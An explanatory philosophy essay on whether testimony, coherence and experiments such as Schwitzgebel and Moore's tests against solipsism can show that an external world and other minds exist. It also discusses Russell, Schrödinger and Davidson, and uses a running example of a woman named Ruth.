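Michael Huemer, who gave an argument of this kind in 1997, later decided that it did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, on his blog Fake Nous, he explains that the condition in the third step is stronger than it needs to be. It is meant to exclude cases where one witness copies another, but it need only require that, once the first witness has reported a dog, the second is more likely to agree if there is a dog than if there isn't. He also revises the idea that a single report has no credibility, so that a report of a dog makes no difference if the other witness does not confirm it. With these changes, two reports can support each other even though neither would make a difference without the other. Huemer still finds coherentism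 implausible, and the change does not help Ruth much, because a sceptic would ask her for a reason to think that witnesses agree more readily when there is a dog.

If witnesses are independent and have some initial credibility, their agreement on a single claim makes it more probable. Even then, a more coherent set of claims is not always more probable than a less coherent one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003 using two sets of three claims. One set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other is more likely if they are more reliable. Any measure of coherence based only on the content of the claims must therefore sometimes rank the sets wrongly. Olsson later proved a similar result. Neither result casts doubt on the three people who saw the dog, but both make it harder for Ruth to argue that her whole picture of the world must be true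 because it is so coherent.

Olsson observes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality but is usually not true. In a detective novel, the witnesses can agree on every detail because one author wrote all their lines. If a demon causes Ruth's experience, the three people who tell her about the dog are like characters in his novel, and their reports are not independent. She therefore cannot refute the demon hypothesis by assuming that they are.

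### Testimony as more experience

In *The Existence of Matter*, Russell considers a natural argument for a common world. He had bought his table from the previous occupant of his room. That man's visual experiences of the table ended when he left, but Russell confidently expected to have similar ones. Something that stayed in the room seems to have produced both men's experiences. Russell objects that this argument assumes there was a previous occupant. He knows other people only by how they look and sound to him, and their testimony "itself consists of sense-data".

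Some attempts to prove that there is an external world assume that other people exist. Sanchez-Guillen and Vázquez (2009), in *On the objective existence of physical processes*, develop the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that things he merely imagined did not exist for other people and so did not exist objectively. They add that we test our ideas by comparing them with other people's, which are external to us, and conclude that denying the external world would be inconsistent. But a sceptic suspends judgment about the external world, including other people, rather than denying it.

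Ruth therefore seems to be caught in a circle:

1. She can rely on Daniel's report of the dog only if she has reason to think that he has a mind and has seen it.
2. Her evidence that he has a mind comes from his body.
3. She can be sure that his body is real, and not part of a hallucination, only if other people confirm it.

The third claim is false if the order in her own experience already gives her good reason to believe in bodies. She can then infer from their behaviour that some of them have minds, and only afterwards use people as witnesses. Asking them will not strengthen her original reason for rejecting the vat hypothesis, but it will tell her a great deal about the world.

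She can also reject the first claim. The calculation about the dog used only the probabilities of the reports, not any facts about minds, so one of the three witnesses could have been a camera over the lawn. Before she decides whether anyone is speaking, Ruth can treat the sounds she hears as data to be explained. When she seems to see a dog and asks about it, she usually hears the word "dog" in several different voices. When she hears "It's raining" from the next room and goes out, she usually feels drops. These regularities are like Reichenbach's paired shadows, which he explained by a bird outside the cube. Perhaps the best explanation is that there are dogs and rain, and bodies that respond to them.

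Russell gave a more dramatic example in his 1914 lectures, *Our Knowledge of the External World*. Someone shouts "Look out!" and we find that a car was about to kill us. We naturally suppose that the speaker saw the car first, so it existed before we were aware of it. But Russell added that the whole scene might occur in a dream, where people also give unexpected answers and refuse to do as we wish. He thought the only advantage of waking life was that it is more extensive and consistent. If a man dreamt every night about the same people, who had settled characters and grew older over the years, he might find it hard to decide which of his two lives was the dream.

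Russell concluded that the argument from analogy does not very strongly support the belief that other people have minds. He still recommended the belief as a working hypothesis, because it brings order to a vast number of facts and never leads to consequences that we have reason to think false. Once Ruth adopts it, she can learn from testimony about things she has never experienced. In *Non-Demonstrative Inference*, part of a later book, he still held that, as a matter of pure logic, he could have had all his experiences even if other minds did not exist.

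Treating reports as data breaks the circle but limits what they can show. They become part of the experience that a hypothesis has to explain, alongside the look of the cup and the feel of the tea. A computer that produces the look of the dog can produce the voices too. Reports are special because they often contain information that Ruth did not have and can sometimes check afterwards.

### Experiments on solipsism

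SelfAwarePatterns' *proof that the external world exists* (2014) quotes a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* in which a character who fears that he has gone mad tests his sanity. He asks a satellite for a series of its own positions, to five decimal places, and puts the printed reply in a drawer without reading it. Then he spends an hour or more working out the same figures by hand. He reasons that if his own deranged mind had produced the satellite's figures, they could not match his calculations.

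Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, describe three experiments of this kind, which they devised before they knew of Lem's. Their target is radical solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of one's mind. Schwitzgebel was the only subject. He allowed himself knowledge of his experience, memories of the experiments as they went on, and ordinary scientific reasoning, but he did not assume that anything had existed the day before.

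Like Descartes, he did not think that his lack of control over his experience proved there was an external world. He tried willing himself to draw the queen of clubs and seemed to draw the ten of diamonds. But the colours he saw when he closed his eyes were just as unpredictable, and nobody takes those for external objects. He looked instead for signs of something that could reason or remember better than he could.

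In the first experiment, he seemed to remember programming a spreadsheet to mark four-digit numbers as prime or not prime. He took 20 numbers, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and guessed which were prime, allowing himself about two seconds for each. He then ran the program and finally worked out the answers by hand. His guesses matched the hand calculation in 11 of the 20 cases, and the program's answers matched it in 19. When he saw the numbers as Roman numerals, his guesses matched in 13 cases and the program's answers again in 19. He later found that the program's two apparent mistakes were his own, one in a long division and the other in converting a Roman numeral.

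In the second experiment, Schwitzgebel's graduate student Moore twice read him a list of 20 three-digit numbers. Schwitzgebel could recall only seven, though he recognised 14 when they were mixed with new ones. With 20 groups of three letters, he recalled eight and recognised 18. Moore then showed him what he said were the original lists. Schwitzgebel had forgotten most of the items, so he needed a way to check this without trusting Moore. Moore said he had taken the numbers from the decimal expansion of 1/2012, and the letters from every other letter of a passage in Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that the lists followed these rules. The items he had remembered also fitted, and he estimated the chance of such a fit by luck at about one in a million. So the original lists had probably followed the same rules, and something had preserved the items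 he had forgotten.

In the third experiment he played 20 games of speed chess against Moore, with about five seconds for each move. He lost 17 and drew one.

A solipsist can reply that experiences follow laws of their own. When Schwitzgebel seems to move his eyes to the left, for example, what he sees shifts to the right. Perhaps the sight of the word "prime" likewise follows the sight of certain numerals. Schwitzgebel and Moore answer that the primes 1867 and 3023 look no more alike than 1867 and 1387, which is not prime. The law would have to depend on a mathematical property that was not in Schwitzgebel's experience when the word appeared. For the lists, the solipsist would need a law that connected sounds Schwitzgebel had forgotten with letters he saw later.

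The reply is good mainly because testing for a prime takes several steps, and on the solipsist's view those steps do not happen anywhere. The complexity of such laws matters less, since a program that tests for primes takes only a few lines and the corresponding law could be quite short. The missing steps are harder to accept in chess, where Schwitzgebel met a long series of moves whose point he saw only after they had beaten him. He might dream of losing to a master, but he thinks a dream would be vague about the moves or get them wrong. If some hidden part of his mind were good enough at chess to supply the moves, radical solipsism would still be false.

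Schwitzgebel and Moore say that the thing that calculates, remembers and wins may be material or divine, an evil demon, or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel. The experiments are therefore evidence against Rinard's suggestion that perhaps only experiences exist, but not against the hypothesis that he is a brain in a vat, since the vat's computer could easily tell which numbers are prime. Nor are they evidence that Moore feels anything. A chess program could have beaten Schwitzgebel as easily, and he and Moore accept that this would have served just as well.

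Schwitzgebel tentatively concludes that Moore exists. In a footnote, Moore agrees that he himself exists, but doubts that he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. Moore always knew more than Schwitzgebel in these experiments, so he cannot use them to reason his way out of solipsism.

### Why separate experiences agree

Suppose Ruth does accept that other people have minds. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger thought the agreement between people's experiences was then very puzzling. In an essay from the last year of his life, which Mohrhoff (2019) quotes in *"B" is for Bohr*, he wrote that nobody's consciousness ever enters anybody else's, yet large parts of our experiences are so similar in structure that we say we all live in the same world. He thought only two hypotheses could account for this, and he called both irrational and mystical. One is that a real world of bodies causes everyone's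 experiences. The other, which he preferred and found in the Upanishads, ancient Indian philosophical texts, is that there is really only one mind, of which we are all aspects.

Schrödinger objected that the first hypothesis explains nothing, because saying that a real world causes everybody's agreement only restates that everybody agrees. He was right that Ruth can never compare the dog itself with her experience of it. But the hypothesis also explains how people's experiences differ. Ruth sees the dog's left side from the kitchen, a neighbour sees its right side from across the road, and someone with closed eyes sees nothing. One dog in one place, together with the geometry of perspective and some facts about eyes, accounts for all of this. If these people are all aspects of one mind, it is still unclear why that mind should see a dog from several positions at once, and never two different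 dogs in the same place. Berkeley's God, who gives everyone suitable experiences, would explain the agreement better than a single mind does. So even if Ruth may rely on other minds, their agreement supports a common source of experience more strongly than it supports matter.

The American philosopher John Searle used communication to argue that we perceive real objects directly. When he talks to you about "this table", he has to assume that you both mean the same table and therefore both perceive it. Mohrhoff answers that this shows only that the two people's experiences correspond, which is what astonished Schrödinger. Searle has also shown at most that we must assume a common table when we talk, and that assumption may be false.

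Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, denied that Ruth could start with her own sealed-off experience and then wonder whether anyone else's matched it. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), he argued that knowledge of one's own mind, of other minds and of the world depend on each other, and that none of them comes first. He used the image of a triangle, which could be formed by a child, her father and a dog. The child learns to say "dog" when a dog is nearby. Many things cause her to say it, including the dog, the light from its coat and the activity in her eyes, and nothing in the child alone settles which of them she is talking about. But her father responds to the dog too, and to what she says. The lines from the child and the father meet at the dog, so that is what the word is about. Davidson thought the child also gets the idea of being wrong from this, because her response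 and her father's sometimes differ.

If Davidson is right, Ruth doesn't need to decide which of bodies, minds and witnesses to establish first, because she could not have had thoughts about any of them without the others. But she may not need another person to get the idea of a mistake. Reaching for a cup and closing her hand on air might be enough. The sceptic can also ask whether there really were other people or only seemed to be. Davidson would reply that mere appearances could not have given her words their meaning. Like Putnam's similar argument about vats, this doesn't rule out that scientists put Ruth's brain in a vat last night, and that a computer is producing all three of the witnesses who now tell her about the dog on the lawn.
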